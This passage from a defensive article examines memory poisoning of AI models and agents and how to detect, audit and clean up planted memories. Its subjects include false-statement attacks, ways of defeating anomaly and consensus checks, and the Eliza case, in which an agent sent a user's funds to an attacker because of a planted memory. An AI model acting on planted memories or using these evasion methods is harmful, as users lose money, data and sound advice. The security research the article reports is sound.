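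No head played this role in every model, so a monitor would have to track different heads in each. The researchers also selected the most informative heads from a large number using only 125 documents, so some of those gaps would probably shrink on new documents. They don't report testing the probes or the attention signal against adaptive attacks, and they leave adding either to a working memory system for future work.

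### False statements that contain no instruction

Scanners and probes of this kind look for a payload, and some planted memories don't need one. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested Aegis, a memory system his company develops. Aegis screens every entry in four stages: it checks the structure, searches for passwords and other secrets, looks for fixed patterns that match injected commands, and optionally uses a language model. It caught 83.2 percent of indirect prompt injections and flagged only 1.5 percent of harmless sentences written to contain suspicious words.

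He then added 360 plain false statements about users, written as ordinary chat. In one, a user had 15 Spotify playlists instead of the real 20. Aegis refused none of them. They made up 1.2 percent of the stored entries, and an assistant using this memory answered 30 percent of questions correctly, down from 85 percent.

Karunanidhi argues that better screening wouldn't help, because nothing in the text of a false sentence distinguishes it from a true one. To catch a false claim about how many playlists a user has, for example, the checker would need the correct number, which would make the memory unnecessary. This argument applies to checks that examine only the text of an entry. A check that also uses the sentence's source and what the user typed has more evidence for judging the entry.

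His experiment skipped the step in which an assistant decides what to save, because the false statements went straight to the memory system as untrusted entries. If an assistant saves only on request, the planted text must include something that looks like a request, which a scanner can detect. Scanning is weakest for assistants that pick out facts on their own, as products increasingly do, because they will save a plain statement that contains no request. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* similarly distinguishes attacks that leave a visible pattern in the text from those that don't, and concludes that existing defenses against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning.

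### Rules that don't depend on the model's judgment

All the defenses so far rely on a model or classifier recognizing an attack. A fixed rule in the software works no matter how convincing the payload is. The simplest such rule switches off memory writes whenever outside content is in the context.

OpenAI's restriction on connected apps and Google's on Gemini's memory tool, both described earlier, were partial versions of this rule. Rehberger's delayed write got around Google's, so the rule has to apply for as long as the outside text remains in the context. It also has to cover every route by which outside text can enter. In the 2026 website checks, uploaded documents planted false memories in ChatGPT, so it evidently had no such rule for them. To apply the rule to a background process that reviews old chats, the software would have to record which chats contained outside text.

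The rule could be very inconvenient. A user who uploads a lease and then says "remember that I'm moving in May" would have to repeat it in a new conversation, even though the note has nothing to do with the lease. An agent that handles incoming email has outside text in its context nearly all the time, so the rule would leave it with almost no memory.

A milder rule lets only the user's own words into memory. Bhowmik tested such a rule and found that it used no extra tokens and blocked nothing. The test conversations named each speaker but had no field showing whether a message came from the user or an outside source, so the software treated every message as the user's and the rule had nothing to block. Its effect on normal use is still unknown. The rule also wouldn't stop prefilled "Summarize with AI" links, because their text arrives as the user's message.

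Experiments on recall give some idea of how much keeping untrusted content out of memory could reduce an assistant's accuracy. Karunanidhi ran a test with no attack present, in which the entries needed to answer each question had all come through an untrusted channel. When he made Aegis rank untrusted entries low enough to resist his attack, the share of correct answers fell from 86 to 4 percent, and the assistant nearly always said it didn't know. A rule that kept those entries out of memory from the start would have much the same effect. This is the worst case, since the memories stored for most users also contain plenty that they said themselves.

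Other designs admit outside content but limit what it can do. In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026), an entry from an untrusted source can't trigger actions. Anything the agent derives from that entry, such as a summary of a hostile page, is also labeled untrusted. According to Karunanidhi, the paper proves that the system must record an entry's origin when it saves the entry, because an attacker can disguise an origin inferred later from the entry's content or history. The limit on actions would stop an agent from uploading a user's files to an outside address. It may do less about Brand X, since putting a drink at the top of a list probably doesn't count as an action.

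*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) proposes keeping untrusted candidate memories separate from trusted memory. Only the surrounding software can promote a candidate, and only as a structured entry with little authority, never as free text. A field for the user's preferred language, for example, could hold "French" but not a standing order to upload files. The paper describes the resulting loss of expressiveness as an intentional tradeoff between security and usability. A false memory could still get through if it fit a field, such as a planted preference for Brand X in a field for favorite drinks.

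### Asking the user

The user is best placed to spot a false preference because they know whether they like Brand X. An assistant could ask them before it saves anything, whereas ChatGPT and Gemini have shown notices after saving the entry.

How the user is asked to confirm a memory matters. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* includes an attack in which the hidden command takes effect only after the user gives an ordinary reply, such as "yes", without meaning to approve a memory. The plain warning and the marking reminder have a similar gap, because both let the model save information from a document if the user confirms it, and the model decides what counts as confirming. The request would be safer if the software, not the model, made it in a separate window showing the exact sentence to be saved and the document it came from. Hidden text could still influence the sentence, but it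 couldn't change what the user's click means.

Users may still approve a false entry. "You prefer Brand X drinks" would look odd to someone who had only asked about sugar. A note that the user wants fewer false alarms from the login monitor is easier to approve without scrutiny, and it does more harm.

Frequent questions also lead people to click without reading. Suppose a user gives the assistant five documents a day, each document leads to one question, and 1 document in 10,000 is poisoned. The user would answer about 1,800 questions a year and meet a poisoned document about once every five and a half years. The assistant would ask fewer questions if it asked only when a proposed note shares its content with the document, and not when the note repeats what the user typed. Pulipaka and colleagues did not systematically evaluate user review, so it is unknown how often people would catch a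 planted memory this way.

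## Finding a planted memory after it has been stored

Someone looking for the Brand X entry a month after the assistant saved it has few clues. The marketing page is no longer in the context, the entry reads like an ordinary preference, and most of the user's conversations look normal because they aren't about drinks.

A conversation can look normal even when the model has received a planted memory. In *An RL Framework for Persistent Memory Attacks on LLM Agents*, a Stanford student project, Arora and Menon trained an attacker to plant believable memories that a search would rank highly. The agent could look up the correct value with a tool, and it often received the false memory and still answered correctly. But the false memory stays in the store and may mislead the agent on a later request for which it has no such tool.

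### How long it takes to see one effect

Suppose an investigator doesn't suspect any particular entry and simply watches the user's sessions for something odd. For planted preferences and related requests, Pulipaka and colleagues measured a retrieval rate of 95.0 percent and a usage rate of 61.1 percent with GPT-5.5. Assume that 2 percent of the user's sessions touch on the memory's topic, and that the memory never affects the others. The chance of an effect in any one session is then

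p = 0.02 × 0.950 × 0.611 ≈ 0.0116

or about 1 in 86. The chance of no effect in n sessions is (1 − p)^n. For a 95 percent chance of at least one effect, this has to fall to 0.05, which gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 257

where ln is the natural logarithm. At three sessions a day, 257 sessions take almost three months. The usage rate comes from only 95 sessions, and its margin of error alone would put the answer anywhere from about 220 to 310.

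This assumes that the investigator recognizes every effect, which is unlikely when the effect is a drink at the top of a shopping list. The table shows how many sessions it takes to reach a 95 percent chance under other assumptions.

| Share of sessions on the topic | Every effect recognized | One effect in five recognized |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51 | 257 |
| 2% | 257 | 1,289 |
| 0.5% | 1,031 | 5,160 |

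The formula also treats sessions as independent, with the same chance of an effect each time, but real sessions on a topic come in clusters. A user planning a party may ask about drinks five times in a week and then not again until the next party, so the wait could be much shorter or much longer than 257 sessions.

A second kind of dependence matters more, because the measured rates are averages over many memories that may differ from one another. If every memory worked on 58 percent of related requests (0.950 × 0.611), the investigator would eventually see an effect. If instead 58 percent of memories always worked and the rest never did, the averages would be the same, but the chance of seeing an effect would never exceed 58 percent, however long the investigator watched. The actual pattern is probably somewhere between these two cases.

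### Single steps and whole histories

Testers face a similar problem when they check an agent one step at a time. Hadis Karimipour and a colleague studied 2,614 simulated attacks and found that such checks could miss attacks that waited for a trigger or changed the agent's behavior gradually. The colleague's article in The Conversation, which Stuff republished, lists two other types of attack in the study, chain poisoning and policy rewriting.

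In some attacks, the agent's behavior also looked more worrying at one stage and less worrying at the next, before the attack developed. The researchers call this pattern non-monotonic. An investigator who stopped looking when the behavior improved would have missed the attack.

The researchers recommend testing that follows an agent through a series of interactions. Their article gives no detection rates for either approach. A tester also has an advantage over an investigator, because the tester planted the memory and knows where the series begins.

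### Recording where a memory came from

A provenance record would give an investigator that starting point. *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Faizan's post for the security company Forcepoint, gives an example of a record that holds the remembered sentence, the address and type of its source, the component that wrote it, the date, and whether the user confirmed it. With such a record for the Brand X entry, an investigator would see that the entry came from a marketing page and could search for others from the same page.

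The software has to make this record when the memory is written, and it has to fill in the source itself, because a model that mistook a sentence on the page for the user's own words would list the user as the source.

Some designs protect stored memories with a signature. *MemSentry* (2026) describes one of them, SMSR, which attaches to each entry a code that only software with a secret key can compute. The code shows whether an outsider has forged or altered the entry. Signatures do little against sleeper memory poisoning, because the victim's own assistant writes the false entry and the software signs it as usual.

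*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) raises the same objection for agents with a hijacked plugin. A valid signature proves that an authorized component wrote an entry, but the entry can still be false. The researchers built a defense of this type and report that forged entries from a hijacked component got past it.

Provenance doesn't help with prefilled "Summarize with AI" links, because their prompts count as the user's own messages, but the web address also contains the prompt. Microsoft (2026) shows such addresses for Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok. A company that logs full addresses can recover the prompt's exact wording if it still has the log when someone becomes suspicious.

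A record of who wrote an entry doesn't show which later sessions used it. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026), whose subtitle reports "a falsified standalone detector", examines whether an investigator can detect poisoning from an agent's log of tool calls alone. If the agent looks up a memory by calling a tool, the lookup appears in the log. If the software around the model searches the store and inserts the memory, the lookup isn't logged, although the agent's later actions may still look suspicious.

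All three recall methods described at the start can run in the surrounding software and leave no such entry in the log. The developer can fix this by logging each recall as a separate event. This requires no judgment by a model, but the developer has to do it before the attack because nobody can reconstruct the missing entries afterwards.

### Auditing the stored notes

In an audit, a person or program reads through the stored entries without waiting for one to take effect. As a guide to what to look for, Faizan proposes a risk score that adds up points for several signals.

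| Signal | Points |
|---|---|
| The source is unfamiliar, such as an unknown web page | not specified |
| The wording asks for a lasting effect on future requests | 30 |
| An outside contact, web domain or vendor appears that the organization has not dealt with before | 30 |
| The entry contradicts an existing memory | 40 |
| The subject is sensitive, such as payments, bank details or emergency contacts | 20 |

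Depending on the score, the software would reject the memory, quarantine it, mark it as untrusted or ask the user to confirm it. Faizan puts this check before the memory is saved and suggests another when it is recalled, but an auditor could also apply the same score to memories already in storage.

His post includes a small demonstration program with simpler rules. It gives an entry 25 points for each of four kinds of wording and another 25 if the user hasn't confirmed it, and the agent withholds any memory that reaches 50. An unconfirmed entry that "the user prefers Brand X drinks" gets 25 points and passes. An entry that sends the user's exported files to an outside web domain gets 50 and is withheld. An unconfirmed note that the user's hotel booking is for two nights is also withheld, because "booking" is one of the words the program looks for. Faizan calls the program a proof of concept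 and reports no tests of the score on real memories.

A contradiction check can catch a planted memory only if the store already holds a true entry on the same subject. If the user never mentioned drinks, the Brand X entry contradicts nothing. People also change jobs, diets and opinions, so a store with no planted memories contains contradictions too. A contradiction shows that at least one entry is wrong or out of date, but identifying which one requires checking where the entries came from or asking the user.

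More elaborate scores have the same problem. MIVL, another defense that *MemSentry* describes, combines signs of commands, contradictions, changes in meaning, timing and provenance into a weighted score. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* tested a defense based on trust scores and found that the cutoff was hard to set. A badly chosen cutoff either blocked every entry or let subtle attacks through.

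Other audits look for entries that differ from the rest of the store. *MemAudit* (2026) combines a search for structural anomalies with an estimate of what each memory caused the agent to do. According to *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, an attacker can defeat anomaly checks by making the false entry look ordinary or by planting so many similar entries that they become the norm. Some false entries, such as a preference for a drink, look ordinary without any disguise.

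A memory made for a chosen trigger can be hard to find, even though it contains an odd word or phrase. The triggers in *MemPoison* imitate names, which memory systems tend to preserve when they rewrite a note. An auditor could easily mistake one for the name of a person or product the user knows.

### Screening notes at recall

A check at recall can compare a note with the user's current request, which an audit cannot do. It is also the last chance to stop a planted memory before the model receives it. The researchers behind the GhostWriter email attack tested such a check as part of AM-Sentry, a defense proposed in *When Agents Remember Too Much*. AM-Sentry has a policy for saving memories, with three levels of strictness, and an optional screen at recall.

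In the first version, S1, a model decides only whether the information will be useful. In S2, the model gives the candidate memory four scores from 0 to 1: how identifiable and close to the user its origin is (o), how reliable it seems (r), how much its type resembles an instruction (t), and how useful it is (u). The software then calculates

U = 0.6u + 0.4r

V = t × (1 − o)

and saves the memory only if the usefulness U is above 0.4 and the vulnerability V is below 0.6. The next table applies the paper's suggested scores to the second formula. Bold marks the values that lead to rejection.

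| Type of memory | From a client's email | From an untrusted email | From an unknown source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 0.50 | **0.80** | **1.00** |
| Workflow | 0.35 | 0.56 | **0.70** |
| Preference | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Contact information | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Fact | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

If the model follows the suggested scores, the vulnerability rule can't reject a false preference, whatever its source. It also can't reject a false email address for a colleague, although that is the paper's example of a GhostWriter attack. Only a low usefulness score could keep such entries out.

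S3 replaces these scores with a seven-point checklist. It rejects any candidate that scores below 0.6 for vulnerability, where 0 means the entry could change the agent's behavior, whether through a false address or an explicit command. The software combines the other six scores, and a second model then looks for signs that hidden instructions misled the first model.

With no defense, agents stored the false memory in about 98 percent of attempts. Under S1, GPT-5.4-mini still stored it in about 97 percent and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in about 80 percent. S2 lowered the rate to 71 percent at best for GPT-5.4-mini and to between 70 and 84 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. S3 lowered the average for these three models to 15 percent. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B still stored the false memory in 77 percent of attempts under S3, apparently because it couldn't follow the stricter format.

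The recall screen has a model drop a note if it is irrelevant to the request, contains an instruction, contradicts trusted information, or makes an unverifiable claim from an untrusted outside source. With both S3 and the screen, the average share of attacks that changed the agent's behavior fell below 12 percent for the three larger models and to 20 percent for Llama. Without a defense, it could reach 59 percent.

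It is hard to tell from these figures how much the screen adds to S3. If 15 percent of the false memories reach the store and about 60 percent of those affect the agent, the attack succeeds about 9 percent of the time even without the screen. The evidence for the screen is better where the saving policy was weak. Llama saved 77 percent of the false memories but only 20 percent of attacks succeeded, so the screen probably removed some of those memories. The researchers also found that the screen brought S1 and S2, which had let most of the attacks into the store, to similar levels.

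In the researchers' tests with the A-MEM memory system, turning on the screen or S3 slightly lowered the score for answer accuracy for most models, by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the tests covered one simulated week of office work, and the researchers chose the weights in the formulas by intuition. They did not test an attacker who knew about the defense.

The screen's first three rules don't catch the Brand X entry, because it is relevant to a shopping list, contains no instruction and contradicts nothing. Only the fourth rule could stop it, and that rule only works if the screen has a record that the claim came from an outside page. S2 and S3 pass on a claim's origin when they save a memory. Without that record, the screen would have to infer the origin from the sentence.

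The researchers also ran two existing prompt injection detectors, DataFilter and PromptArmor, on the GhostWriter messages. DataFilter detected none. PromptArmor detected 85 percent of the messages worded as firm orders but only 6 percent of those worded as polite requests or false statements of fact. A planted memory often resembles the second kind after the assistant has paraphrased it, so a detector of this type would probably miss many planted memories among stored notes.

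Some defenses compare recalled memories with one another. A-MemGuard derives a line of reasoning from each recalled memory and treats a memory as suspect if its reasoning departs from the consensus. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that the method works against attacks that plant few entries, but fails when the attacker adds so many forged entries that they become the consensus. *When Agents Remember Too Much* objects that the method doesn't apply to stores of facts, which contain no reasoning to compare. According to *MemSentry*, MEMSHIELD mainly detects groups of planted entries that work together. It may therefore miss a single false preference.

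### Comparing answers with and without an entry

All the checks so far judge an entry by its text or its origin. An investigator can instead measure what the entry does, by giving the model the same request twice:

y₁ = G(U′, R)

y₀ = G(U′, R without m)

Here U′ is the request, R is the set of recalled notes, m is the suspected entry and G is the model. If Brand X tops the list in y₁ and is absent from y₀, the entry probably caused the recommendation. The comparison also accounts for coincidence, since a popular brand that the model would recommend anyway appears in both answers.

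*DriftGuard* (2026) uses a flight-booking agent to illustrate the advantage of testing a memory's effect over checking its text. The agent recalls one memory that looks suspicious but does nothing, and another that looks normal but redirects the payment to the attacker. A check of the text flags the harmless memory, but removing each memory in turn shows that only the normal-looking one changes the agent's action.

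This method needs a copy of the request and of every note recalled with it, so it depends on the recall log. It also takes a lot of computation. *DriftGuard* points out that removing each of K memories in turn takes K full replays of the task, so 15 recalled notes require 15 replays in addition to the original run. An agent's replays have to run in a simulation, or the investigator might send the payment again.

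One pair of answers is rarely enough, because a model's output varies from run to run. Suppose the assistant recommends Brand X in 61 percent of its lists with the entry and in 10 percent without it (the second figure is invented). A single pair would then show the brand only in the list made with the entry about 55 percent of the time (0.61 × 0.90). The investigator therefore has to repeat the comparison several times for each entry.

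Copies of a planted memory can hide its effect. If a summary of an earlier shopping session also records that the user likes Brand X, removing the original entry won't change the assistant's behavior, and the investigator may wrongly conclude that the entry is harmless. In tests by Yang and colleagues, planted text often spread to later entries. Removing entries in groups would help, but the number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of entries. SMSR removes memories at random and combines the resulting verdicts, which may avoid the need to test every group.

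An investigator can make the comparison without waiting for the user to raise the subject. After reading the Brand X entry, the investigator can write a few requests about drinks and try them immediately. At the rates used earlier, each request has a 58 percent chance of showing an effect, so four requests give about a 97 percent chance of at least one, again assuming that they are independent. This takes four requests, compared with 257 sessions of watching. A memory tied to a hidden trigger is harder to test this way, because the investigator has to recognize the trigger in the entry.

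But changing the assistant's answers doesn't prove that an entry is false, because true preferences change answers too. The comparison only identifies which entries affect answers. To find out which of those are false, an investigator still needs to know their source or ask the user.

### Confirming important actions

If a planted memory gets through every earlier check, the software can still stop the agent from acting on it. A fixed rule can require the user's approval before the agent sends money, shares a file outside the organization or changes who has access to something. This works even if no one has found the memory.

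The Princeton AI Lab describes the kind of attack that mandatory user approval is meant to stop. An attacker planted a false message in the memory of Eliza, an agent that can transfer funds and works across platforms such as Discord and Twitter. When a different user later made a legitimate transfer request, Eliza followed the false memory and sent the funds to the attacker's wallet. Berkowitz (2025), in *When AI Agents Misremember*, a summary of this work, calls mandatory approval the most reliable defense at present, though less convenient. He gives no figures for how often people catch a wrong transfer.

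This check is weak because the user did ask for a transfer. If the window shows only "Send the payment?", the user will approve it, since everything they remember requesting is correct. To be useful, the window has to show the recipient, and preferably also that the recipient's address came from a stored memory and not from the request. Even then, few people can tell one long wallet address from another.

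Requiring approval for important actions does not stop planted memories that change only what the assistant writes, such as one that slants an account of tax policy. The developer also has to decide in advance which actions count as important. If the rule covered payments and uploads but not changes to settings, it would not catch Pulipaka and colleagues' example of a security system that raises an alarm only after 50 failed logins.

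### Cleaning up

It is worth copying a planted memory and its provenance record before deleting the memory, because they may be the only remaining evidence of where the attack came from. Deleting the memory may not remove it for good. As OpenAI's advice about old chats and files implies, a background process that reviews past conversations could write the same memory again from the original conversation.

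The next task is to find what the assistant derived from the entry. Yang and colleagues' benchmark distinguishes persistence, in which the original entry survives, from propagation, in which the planted text gets into entries written later. To trace both, the benchmark compares copies of the memory store from before and after the first session. A model then judges whether the store has kept an exact copy of the payload, a rewritten version with the same meaning, a fragment, or nothing.

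A company could do something similar if it kept dated copies of each user's memory store, but it would then hold more personal data. Its task would also be harder than the researchers', because they knew the payload's text. An investigator may know only the paraphrase in the store, which is little help in finding fragments of the payload.

Taint tracking would make this easier. The technique, which comes from older computer security work, marks everything a program derives from untrusted input. SENTINEL, the defense that *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* proposes, applies it to an agent's memory, along with provenance labels. If the assistant used the Brand X entry while writing a summary, the summary would carry the same mark, and an investigator could find both together. SENTINEL was designed to detect forged records of an agent's reasoning, so its results may not hold for a one-line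 preference.

Deleting all these entries protects only future sessions. Someone also has to review what the assistant did while the memory was stored. Suppose the user has three sessions a day and discovers the entry after 90 days. Under the earlier assumptions, about 5 of those 270 sessions were on the topic, and the entry affected about 3 of those 5. If the software logged each recall, the investigator can go straight to the sessions that received the entry. Otherwise they have to search all 270, and many of the answers will look reasonable.

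Some effects are easy to undo once found. An administrator can restore an alarm threshold or withdraw a permission. Nobody can take back a file the agent has uploaded to a stranger, so the user has to treat its contents as public and change any passwords in it. Advice is harder to correct, because the user may have acted on it outside the assistant and forgotten where it came from.

Companies that offer a list of stored memories leave much of the work of finding planted ones to their users. A user who reads the list may notice a simple false preference. But they will probably assume that the assistant misunderstood a remark, and delete the entry without looking for the page that caused it or for other entries from the same source.

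Other planted memories are hard for even a careful reader to notice. Few people remember every instruction they gave an assistant months ago, so a note about how they want reports archived may seem familiar even if they never said it. In a profile written as continuous prose, a false clause is surrounded by true statements. When several people share an agent's memory, as in the Eliza case, a user who finds a strange rule may reasonably assume a colleague added it.
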